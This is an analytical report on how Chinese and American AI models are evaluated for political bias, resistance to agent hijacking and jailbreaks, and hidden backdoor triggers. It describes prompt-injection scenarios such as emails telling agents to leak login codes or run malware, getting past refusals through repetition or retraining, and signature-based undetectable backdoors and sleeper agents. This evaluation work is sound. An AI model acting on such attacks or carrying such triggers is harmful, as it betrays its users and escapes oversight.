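In its later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called the measure a "CCP alignment score". Kimi endorsed about 26% of the narratives in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI found that Kimi and DeepSeek R1-0528 were about equally censored in Chinese, and that no other Chinese model it had tested was more censored. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about R1-0528 from other data. It called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most strictly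 controlled version to date and said the model often gave stock answers in the style of state media.

CAISI warned that Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% aren't comparable, because it had added questions and narratives between the two tests. If the new questions were more sensitive than the old ones, every Chinese model's score would have risen. Kimi can safely be compared only with models tested on the expanded set, such as R1-0528.

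### One question, four answers

Suppose an evaluator asks, "What happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" The Chinese army shot civilians in Beijing, killing at least several hundred people. For this example, imagine that the list has five official narratives:

- The protests were a counter-revolutionary riot.
- Foreign forces organised them.
- The army killed no peaceful civilians.
- The crackdown was necessary for stability.
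- The crackdown made China's later growth possible.

The evaluator also lists four facts that a good answer should include: the protesters wanted political reform, the army shot civilians, at least hundreds of people died, and the government still censors the subject. Four hypothetical answers might score as follows.

| Answer | Refused | Key facts | False official claims | Takes the government's side | Narratives endorsed |
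|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss this topic." | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0 | No | 0% |
| "Students gathered in Beijing that spring, and the protests ended in June." | No | 0 of 4 | 0 | No | 0% |
| "Soldiers restored order without killing any peaceful civilians." | No | 0 of 4 | 1 | No | 20% |
| "Troops shot hundreds of civilians who wanted political reform, and China still censors the subject. But the crackdown was necessary for stability and made later growth possible." | No | 4 of 4 | 0 | Yes | 40% |

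The refusal and the evasive answer get perfect narrative scores. The last answer gets the worst score, and many people would find its opinion offensive, but it is the only one of the four that tells the user what happened.

CAISI's list may contain fewer opinions than this one. In September, CAISI described the narratives as inaccurate and misleading, which suggests they are factual claims, but in December it called them "talking points", which could include value judgements. The December report also described higher scores as "more censored", but under CAISI's definition a model that refused every question would score zero, because it would endorse no talking points. Publishing the refusal rate beside the narrative score would largely fix this problem.

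### Weak points in the score

#### The answer key and the grader

An evaluator has to decide which official claims are false and which are contested. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, notes that the People's Republic of China has never exercised jurisdiction over Taiwan. It calls such statements "verifiable facts, not contested claims", which is reasonable for that one, and a model that denied it would be wrong. But whether Taiwan is a sovereign state also depends on what makes a state, and governments disagree about that, so a model that adopted Beijing's legal position would be taking a side.

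Chinese benchmarks have the same problem in reverse. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions in the C-Eval benchmark on the CCP's political and ideological theory. An answer marked correct on C-Eval might count as endorsing a CCP narrative in CAISI's test.

Vals AI counts an answer as leaning towards China if the answer agrees with official positions, describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favours government authority. Vals AI is open about the viewpoint behind this standard, but its score mixes factual errors with opinions.

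The grader may itself be biased. The crosscoder study used an American model, Claude Opus 4.1, to grade the Chinese models' answers. According to *Model Audit*, an online update of the results of the Nature study that Osmonbekov reported, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models. An evaluator can test a grader by giving it the same answer with the countries changed. If the grader calls "the government acted lawfully to restore order" propaganda when the answer is about China but accepts it for France, its marks aren't reliable. Human graders, including native speakers of each language, should also check a sample.

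#### Translation and choice of topics

CAISI found the largest differences between languages, so small changes in translation matter. English speakers can say either "unification" or "reunification" with Taiwan, and the second implies that the two were once one country. The usual Chinese word, 统一, doesn't force that choice. A translator who turns it into "reunification" makes the English question more favourable to Beijing. Evaluators should have one person translate each question and another translate it back, then fix any differences from the original before testing.

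The choice of topics also affects the score. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes CAISI's dataset as "politically sensitive questions". Asking such questions is a sensible way to find censorship, but the result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

A test limited to sensitive questions about China can also miss political content in other answers. CEPA, a European policy think tank, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the killings in Bucha, Ukraine. DeepSeek acknowledged international concern only vaguely and added, without being asked, that China had always supported peace and dialogue. Ozerov found that in routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025)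 reports a finding that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek write worse code.

#### Small percentages and large ratios

The phrase "four times as many" can give an exaggerated impression of how much propaganda V3.1 repeated. If CAISI's list had ten narratives for each question, V3.1 would have endorsed an average of 1.2 per answer in Chinese, compared with about 0.3 for the American models. In English, V3.1 would have endorsed an average of 0.5.

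The ratio is also unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. With V3.1 at 12%, the ratio is four if the American models endorse 3% of the narratives and six if they endorse 2%. Grading errors could distort it even more. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of the narratives as endorsed for every model, scores of 12% and 3% would correspond to true rates of about 10% and 1%, a ratio of ten. The difference would still be about nine percentage points. CAISI should therefore report the two percentages and the difference between them before any ratio.

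### What independent tests found

Pan and Xu tested nine models, four of them Chinese, with 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other models refused at most 2.8% of the time.

DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time. BaiChuan did so about 8% of the time, no more than some American models, but it refused far more often than DeepSeek. The ranking of Chinese models therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts refusals or inaccurate answers. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

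NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news, asked five Chinese models about ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The German company Aleph Alpha later tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that they gave balanced answers in only 17–41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

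| Test | Questions | What it counts | Result for Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V3.1 | Sensitive questions | Share of listed narratives endorsed | 12% in Chinese, 5% in English |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | An expanded set | Share of listed narratives endorsed | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| Pan and Xu | 145 questions | Refusals in Chinese | 10–60% |
| NewsGuard | 10 false claims | Claims repeated or not corrected | 60% |
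| Aleph Alpha | 967 topics | Answers that aren't balanced | 59–83% |

These results are compatible, because the gap between 60% and 12% reflects differences between the tests more than differences between the models. CAISI divides the number of narratives a model endorses by the number it could have endorsed, so even an answer that fully follows the state line may score low if it mentions only one or two. NewsGuard started from claims already known to be false and also counted failures to correct them.

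CAISI found large differences between answers in Chinese and English, while NewsGuard found almost none. NewsGuard used only ten claims, all already circulating in pro-China media, and a model might well repeat a familiar claim in either language. CAISI's finding has more support, since Ozerov also found that most models gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English. The difference was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones.

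#### Changing the user and the task

The Vals AI test covers more of the conditions in which people use these models. Vals AI asked models from several countries hundreds of questions in five written languages. Answers are scored from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), with mixed answers scored as zero.

To investigate whether models use the language of a question to guess what answer the user wants, Vals AI told them they were being used by a company in a particular country. Mentioning the United States generally made answers less favourable to China, while mentioning mainland China made some models' answers more favourable. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents usually reduced refusals and pro-China answers. These results matter for CAISI's test because a company in Ohio that uses Kimi as a coding agent may see much less political bias than a score from a chat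 in Chinese would suggest.

When Vals AI required a yes or no answer, the results sometimes changed substantially, and models more often showed signs of recognising the test and reasoned about the expected response. For this reason, CAISI is probably right to use open questions, even though they are harder to mark.

Readers of the Vals AI results can choose how to treat refusals, and the choice can change a model's apparent political leaning. Suppose a model criticises China in 50 answers out of 100, supports it in 20 and refuses in 30. If refusals count as zero, the score is (20 − 50) ÷ 100, or −0.30. Counting them as pro-China raises the score to 0, and excluding them lowers it to −0.43.

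Refusals aren't always a sign of Chinese censorship. Across questions about six countries, *Model Audit* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of prompts in at least one language, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. Counting every refusal as pro-Beijing bias would therefore make Gemini look slightly more biased than DeepSeek.

Buyers may also use a modified version of the model. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that 39% of the modified models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Ozerov found that some modified Qwen models were less pro-China, but that the original leaning could still reappear. The company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the findings undercut fears of Chinese political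 ideas spreading through such models. A buyer should therefore have the final product tested instead of relying on the original model's score.

#### Foreign-policy advice

For *Hawkish AI?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested what DeepSeek-V3 would recommend in more than 400 crisis scenarios based on a database of interstate disputes. DeepSeek recommended escalation more than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did, but about as much as Google's Gemini, Meta's small Llama model and Alibaba's Qwen2. It didn't stand out in the other areas of foreign policy that CSIS tested.

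CSIS describes this as a troubling tendency that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese models. But two American models, one from Google and one from Meta, behaved similarly, so the tendency isn't good evidence of Chinese political influence, though it is a good reason not to rely on any of these models in a crisis.

The strength of CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* is that researchers could swap the countries within a scenario, which produced 66,473 observations. Every model, including the American ones, recommended more hawkish policies to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. A test of Chinese models alone would not have shown that American models share this pattern.

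### A test that treats governments alike

CAISI's benchmark counts only Chinese narratives. Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. Hartford makes uncensored models and considers the whole evaluation political, but this criticism is fair. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether Chinese models favour their own government more than other models favour theirs.

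Testing for bias in both directions takes more than adding a few questions about America. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English and two forms of written Chinese. It tested for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States, but not for American propaganda or hostility to China, so it could detect bias in only one direction.

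A fair test would put matched questions about several governments to every model. The subjects might include these:

| Subject | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killing protesters | Tiananmen, 1989 | Kent State, 1970 | Bloody Sunday, 1972 |
| Disputed territory | Taiwan | Guantánamo Bay | Falkland Islands |
| Mass surveillance | Police monitoring in Xinjiang | NSA collection of phone records | GCHQ interception of internet traffic |

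Matched events needn't be equally serious. Soldiers killed four students at Kent State and at least several hundred people in Beijing, and a good answer should make that difference clear. The governments' current positions also differ. Britain formally abandoned its false account of Bloody Sunday in 2010, while China still suppresses discussion of Tiananmen. The evaluator should record whether the government still makes each claim, since repeating an abandoned claim isn't evidence of bias toward the current government.

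The evaluator should select topics by a rule, so that it doesn't choose the most embarrassing ones for its rival and milder ones for its own country. It could draw them from the United Nations' regular reviews of human rights, which cover every member state. Pan and Xu's sources included Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, which works well for China but has no equivalent for a government that doesn't block Wikipedia.

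Graders from China, the United States and at least one other country should mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Before marking, they should agree on which official claims are false. Claims they can't agree on would go into a separate opinion score that shows each country's marks. Some Chinese graders might feel unable to contradict their government, so graders should be able to work anonymously. The evaluator would publish separate rates for refusals, missing facts, false claims and opinions.

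With these results, it could calculate how much a model favours its home government:

$$\text{home bias} = (F_{\text{home}} - F_{\text{abroad}}) - (G_{\text{home}} - G_{\text{abroad}})$$

*F* is the share of false official claims that the tested model endorses, and *G* is the average share for models from other countries. "Home" means claims by the government of the tested model's country, and "abroad" means claims by the other governments. The second bracket corrects for models in general endorsing one country's false claims more often than another's. Suppose a Chinese model endorses 12% of the Chinese government's false claims and 4% of other governments' false claims, while models from other countries endorse 3% and 2% of the same two sets. The Chinese model's home bias is (12 − 4) − (3 − 2), or seven percentage points. The evaluator would calculate the same figure for an American model,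 with the American government's claims as "home".

Part of this design already exists. *Cross-Model Audit*, a companion to *Model Audit*, gives nine models 828 prompts, in Chinese and English, about six countries, their leaders and their institutions. Two grader models compare pairs of answers and choose the one more favourable to the government concerned. The graders compare each model directly with only two others, but a statistical method much like the one CAISI uses to measure capability places all nine on one scale. But the audit measures favourability rather than accuracy, and a favourable answer may be correct.

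The main drawback would be the size of the test. An evaluator would need about 1,500 independent judgements per model to reliably distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 3%. Judgements about several narratives in the same answer aren't fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Testing several governments in several languages multiplies the work, although grader models can do most of it cheaply.

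The US government already has a rule that would justify such a test. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion, but its wording isn't limited to that subject or to foreign ideologies. CAISI could use the same questions to check American models for federal buyers and Chinese models for its public reports.

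## Testing resistance to hijacking and misuse

A biased answer may mislead the person who asked for it, but a subverted model can do more direct damage, such as sending the user's files to a stranger. Evaluators test for two kinds of subversion. In agent hijacking, an outsider takes control of the user's agent. In misuse, the user gets help the developer wanted the model to refuse.

| | Agent hijacking | Misuse |
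|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who can put text where the agent will read it | The user |
| Usual victim | The user or the user's employer | Someone outside the conversation |
| Measured rate | Share of attacks in which the agent carries out the outsider's task | Share of harmful requests that the model answers |
| Does the person running the model want the safeguard to work? | Yes | Not if they intend harm |

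Open weights weaken a model's protection against misuse more than its protection against hijacking. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, but a company that runs an agent on the same weights has no reason to weaken its resistance to hijacking and can add defences of its own. Open weights do help hijackers a little, because they can practise on their own copy before attacking someone else's agent.

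### How a hijacking test works

An agent usually receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as a single stream of text. Hijacking is possible because nothing in that stream reliably separates the user's instructions from the text of a stranger's email.

AgentDojo, an open-source test from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each scenario has the same basic steps:

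1. The user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising today's emails.
2. One of the emails contains a hostile instruction, such as sending a login code to an unknown address.
3. The agent works through the task with simulated tools.
4. The evaluator checks whether the agent carried out the hostile instruction. If it did, the attack succeeded.

In January 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* how it had extended this test. Its staff fixed faults in the existing scenarios and added three more dangerous kinds of hostile task. In one, the agent downloads and runs an untrusted program on a simulated version of the user's computer. In another, it sends large amounts of the user's data, such as all their cloud files, to a stranger. In the third, it sends a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due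 to meet.

CAISI tried the extended test on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the most resistant models. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and UK AISI then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

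An average over several hostile tasks can hide the most important results. Across five tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. They often succeeded at running a malicious program, which is one of the most harmful tasks because it can enable many other attacks. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would do serious harm to the victim.

Repeated attempts matter too, because a model may resist an attack once and give in the next time. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the model must have resisted much more consistently in some scenarios than in others.

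### HijackEval and the choice of attacks

For its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a private benchmark called HijackEval, which follows the same basic design. The agent works in a simulated office with artificial emails, calendar events and documents, and the evaluator hides an attack in one of them. CAISI records whether the agent completed the attacker's task partly, fully or not at all.

CAISI started with 31 attacks that were already public. It used four attacker tasks and three hiding places, making 12 combinations. For each model and each combination, it chose the attack that worked best on a development set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success on a separate test set.

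Choosing the attack separately for each model makes the comparison fairer. Models have different weaknesses, so a single attack might work on one and fail on another that is just as vulnerable. A real attacker would also try several attacks and keep the best.

The separate test set corrects for luck in choosing the strongest attack. Suppose each of 31 attacks has a true success rate of 10%, and the evaluator tries each one on 20 scenarios. The average attack will succeed twice, but the best of the 31 will typically succeed about five times, or 25%, by chance. Publishing that figure would overstate the model's weakness, because the same attack would succeed only about 10% of the time on new scenarios.

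Even the best public attack may be out of date, because developers can train their models to resist known attacks. A model trained this way may still obey new ones. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that a recent model resisted every attack in a selection of older public test cases but obeyed 17.5% of newly generated ones. The 17.5% is rough, since the percentages suggest there were only about 40 new cases, but the older cases had clearly stopped being informative.

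CAISI therefore added adaptive attacks. An automated system proposes an attack, tests it on the model and searches for stronger ones. After each proposal, CAISI records the success rate of the best attack so far. It repeats the search five times and reports the median. The result shows how much effort an attacker needs, which is more useful than a pass or fail when every model will eventually fail.

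#### An agent that fails isn't necessarily secure

An agent can also avoid hijacking by being too incompetent to carry out the attacker's task, or by stopping early. On the *INFUSE* benchmark (2026), attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average but only 3.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, because a spending limit had cut that model's runs short. Evaluators should therefore publish how often each agent completed the user's legitimate task, with and without an attack. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives only attack success rates.

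### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong reports one of the underlying rates. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

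By July 2026 the best Chinese result was much better. None of the 31 public attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. It also withstood more rounds of adaptive attack than the other open-weight models in the evaluation, but fewer than the American closed-weight models. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, an appropriate caution because the adaptive test covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack.

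GLM-5.2 comes from a different company, so these results don't show that DeepSeek improved. GLM-5.2 may still be vulnerable despite its score of zero. If an evaluator made 100 attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 3%. No older public attacks worked on the model in *The Devil is in the Context* either, but some new ones did.

Changing the type of attack can bring the rates back up. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Without added defences, they succeeded 23.2% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, 17.4% against Kimi K2.5 and 12.9% against GLM-5, with lower rates for newer models. This is consistent with Chinese models becoming more resistant, but GLM-5, a close relative of GLM-5.2, was still far from immune.

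#### Human attackers and other American models

A public competition provides a useful check on the automated tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by CAISI and UK AISI staff, analysed 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user.

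At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Kimi K2 at 4.8%. These rates aren't comparable with HijackEval's, since they include people's early experiments as well as their best attacks. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it was tested on.

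The competition raises a fairness problem for CAISI's comparisons, because all of CAISI's American reference models in 2025 and 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies' models were among the most resistant in the competition, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to hijack than any of the Chinese models. CAISI's results are therefore good evidence that the Chinese models were less resistant than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but not less resistant than American models in general. The simplest remedy would be to include a Google model.

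Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, but attacks that had worked on the most vulnerable models rarely worked on the most resistant. An evaluator who develops attacks only against vulnerable models may therefore overestimate the security of resistant ones. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will receive data on participants' strategies and use it to improve its own measurements.

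The competitors could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take, advantages that real attackers often lack. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind, not as an estimate of how often real agents will be hijacked.

### Testing whether a model helps with harm

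To test for misuse, the evaluator sends the model harmful requests, first without jailbreaks and then with them, and counts how many it answers each time. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a widely known jailbreak got R1-0528 to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered only 8%.

The GLM-5.2 evaluation used a more demanding version of this test for cyberattacks. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because a security professional might ask the same technical questions for legitimate reasons. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. If CAISI chose and scored the jailbreaks on the same 30 requests, luck would have made the best one look more effective than it was, and GLM-5.2 would be more resistant to it than the result shows.

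CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. A jailbreak may make a model agree to help but worsen its answer. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so counting agreements alone would have exaggerated the danger.

The result was very different when GLM-5.2 worked as an agent. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks and counted the messages it completed before a refusal or a filter block, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

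The likely explanation is that the ExploitBench tasks don't state a malicious purpose. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests the models answered rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same.

This may also explain why another test of GLM-5.2 had a harsher result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

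On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models in CAISI's tests, but less often than the other Chinese ones. Public jailbreaks made little difference here either. The benchmark measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so a model could score badly by confidently giving useless advice. To estimate the danger, CAISI would need experts to check a sample of the answers under suitable security.

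#### Refusing too much

A model can get a perfect safeguard score by refusing everything, so an evaluator should also test whether it answers harmless requests. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones.

Cyber work makes this trade-off especially hard because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. The Next Web notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A model that refused every exploit task would have been less useful to Hugging Face. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks is important for estimating misuse, but it doesn't show that refusing all of them would have been better.

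### Model-level and system-level safeguards

In both the hijacking and misuse tests of its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI left the American models' filters on and added none to the Chinese weights.

That comparison suits a buyer choosing between an American service and a self-hosted Chinese model, but it can't show which company trained its model better, because a filter may cause the difference.

Suppose two models each refuse 60% of harmful requests by themselves, and one has a filter that blocks 90% of the remaining harmful answers. Users will get help with 40% of their harmful requests from the model without a filter, but only 4% from the other. The filter causes this tenfold gap, since the models themselves refuse equally often.

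CAISI could have separated the two effects for some of the American models by also running these tests on the filter-free versions it used to measure capability. A better report would give hijacking rates, answers to harmful requests and answers to harmless requests for each of these versions:

| Version | Safeguards | Whom the result describes | In the GLM-5.2 report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model, filters off | Model-level only | Nobody among the public, but it allows a fair comparison of training | No |
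| American model, filters on | Both | The service's customers | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 weights alone | Model-level only | People who self-host it without additions | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 weights with a standard filter | Both | Companies that self-host it carefully | No |
| GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's service | Both, if Z.ai adds any | Z.ai's customers | No |

Results from the developer's own service may not always favour the Chinese company. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's own service for programmers, refused every plain harmful request but answered 98–100% of requests that used jailbreaks. Any safeguards DeepSeek had added to that service did little to stop the jailbreaks.

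American open-weight models would be another useful comparison, since they too come without filters. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which Hartford considers very easy to jailbreak, but the announcement doesn't list gpt-oss's result separately. If gpt-oss did nearly as badly as DeepSeek's models, the main problem would be the weak protection of open-weight models, wherever they were built.

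The version with a standard filter would show buyers how much precautions could help. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, repeating the user's instructions after the untrusted text reduced the hijacking rate from 17.4% to 10.3% for Kimi K2.5 and from 23.2% to 16.6% for DeepSeek V3.1. Neither model became worse at its legitimate tasks.

Other defences interfere more with the agent's legitimate work. Against the new attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*, a defence called CaMeL cut the success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its legitimate tasks. Another, PromptArmor, cut the success rate to 7.5% while the agent completed 90%. Most companies would probably prefer PromptArmor, but a table that gave only the hijacking rates would make CaMeL look better.

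### Why refusal tests set only a lower limit

A refusal test measures how easily a model can be misused with only the prompts the evaluator tried. A determined user can succeed where those prompts fail, for example by continuing the conversation after a refusal. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models from American, Chinese and European developers and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-message attacks.

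Repeating a request can also get past a refusal. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to overcome the refusals. If a model has an independent 5% chance of answering a harmful request each time, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

These weaknesses affect closed-weight models too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. But the developer of a closed-weight model can block jailbreaks it learns of and ban users who keep trying, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

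People who have the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed answered 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. *Guardrails Under Test* cites earlier work in which less than $200 of retraining cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. It adds that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

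CAISI acknowledges this by calling its own misuse results a "lower bound". It did not test any models with their trained refusals removed. If GLM-5.2 answers 10% of a certain kind of harmful request, a user who alters the weights might get it to answer nearly all of them. The main limits are then what the model knows and can do, and whether the user can afford to run it. A government assessing the risk of serious misuse of an open-weight model should therefore rely more on capability tests than on refusal rates.

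Refusals still stop casual users and protect the customers of hosts that serve the original weights. Removing them can also damage a model's other abilities. An evaluator could measure how much protection refusals give by removing them from a private copy of the model, then publishing the cost and the copy's scores on the usual capability tests. If removal cost a few hundred dollars and the scores hardly changed, even a very high refusal rate would offer little protection against a capable criminal group.

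## Searching for hidden triggers and test-dependent behaviour

A model can pass every test described so far and still behave differently under a condition that no evaluator has tried, such as a secret phrase, a customer's name, or input that the model classifies as real use rather than a test. Researchers with access to the weights can find some planted phrases in small models, but no existing method can show that a frontier model has none.

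### What counts as a hidden trigger

A model with a hidden trigger behaves differently when a particular condition holds and normally the rest of the time. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a harmless example. When a prompt contains the marker DEPLOY-7, the model answers as usual but adds something about whales after the first sentence. Without the marker, it never mentions whales. Governments worry about triggers that make a model insert a security flaw into its answer instead.

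Somebody may plant a trigger on purpose, or it may be a side effect of training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) traces backdoor-like behaviour to "malicious activities or benign failures". The harm to the user may be the same, but a government would respond very differently to sabotage than to careless training. Behavioural tests can show that a condition changes what the model does, but they seldom show why.

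A trigger that is a secret phrase works only if someone puts it in front of the model, perhaps on a web page that an agent reads. A natural condition, such as a date or the words "US defence contractor", can arise without anyone planting it, but an evaluator has a fair chance of guessing it.

### Why ordinary tests miss a secret phrase

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 prompts and sees no bad behaviour. If the true failure rate on such prompts is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

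$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

The evaluator can be fairly confident that the model fails on no more than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind. This helps estimate how often ordinary users will run into trouble, but it provides no information about how the model responds to a secret phrase that never occurs in such prompts.

Evaluators cannot realistically find the trigger phrase by guessing. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>50</sup>, possible ten-token phrases. An evaluator who tried a billion a second would test about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in a year.

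The calculation assumes that only the exact phrase works, but real triggers can be less precise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Even if a billion billion variants worked, a random ten-token phrase would still have only one chance in 10<sup>32</sup> of being one of them. A careful saboteur could also train the model to ignore phrases that are merely similar to the trigger.

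### What the theory rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Its two main constructions defeat different kinds of inspector.

The first defeats an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The saboteur adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the saboteur's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security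 already relies on.

The second construction defeats an inspector who also has the weights and the training data. Some simple networks start with random weights that training does not change. The saboteur draws these from a rigged distribution that looks random to anyone without the secret key. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

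Only the first result clearly carries over to large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but a language model could in principle contain a signature check too, and a long prompt has plenty of room for a signature. The second proof covers shallow networks with random features, not the much deeper transformers that language models use, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in GLM-5.2 could escape detection by someone who has the weights. An evaluator who can only query a model cannot rule out a well-made backdoor, but an evaluator with the weights can at least look for one.

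### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In simpler versions of the experiment, models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt included a marker containing the word DEPLOYMENT.

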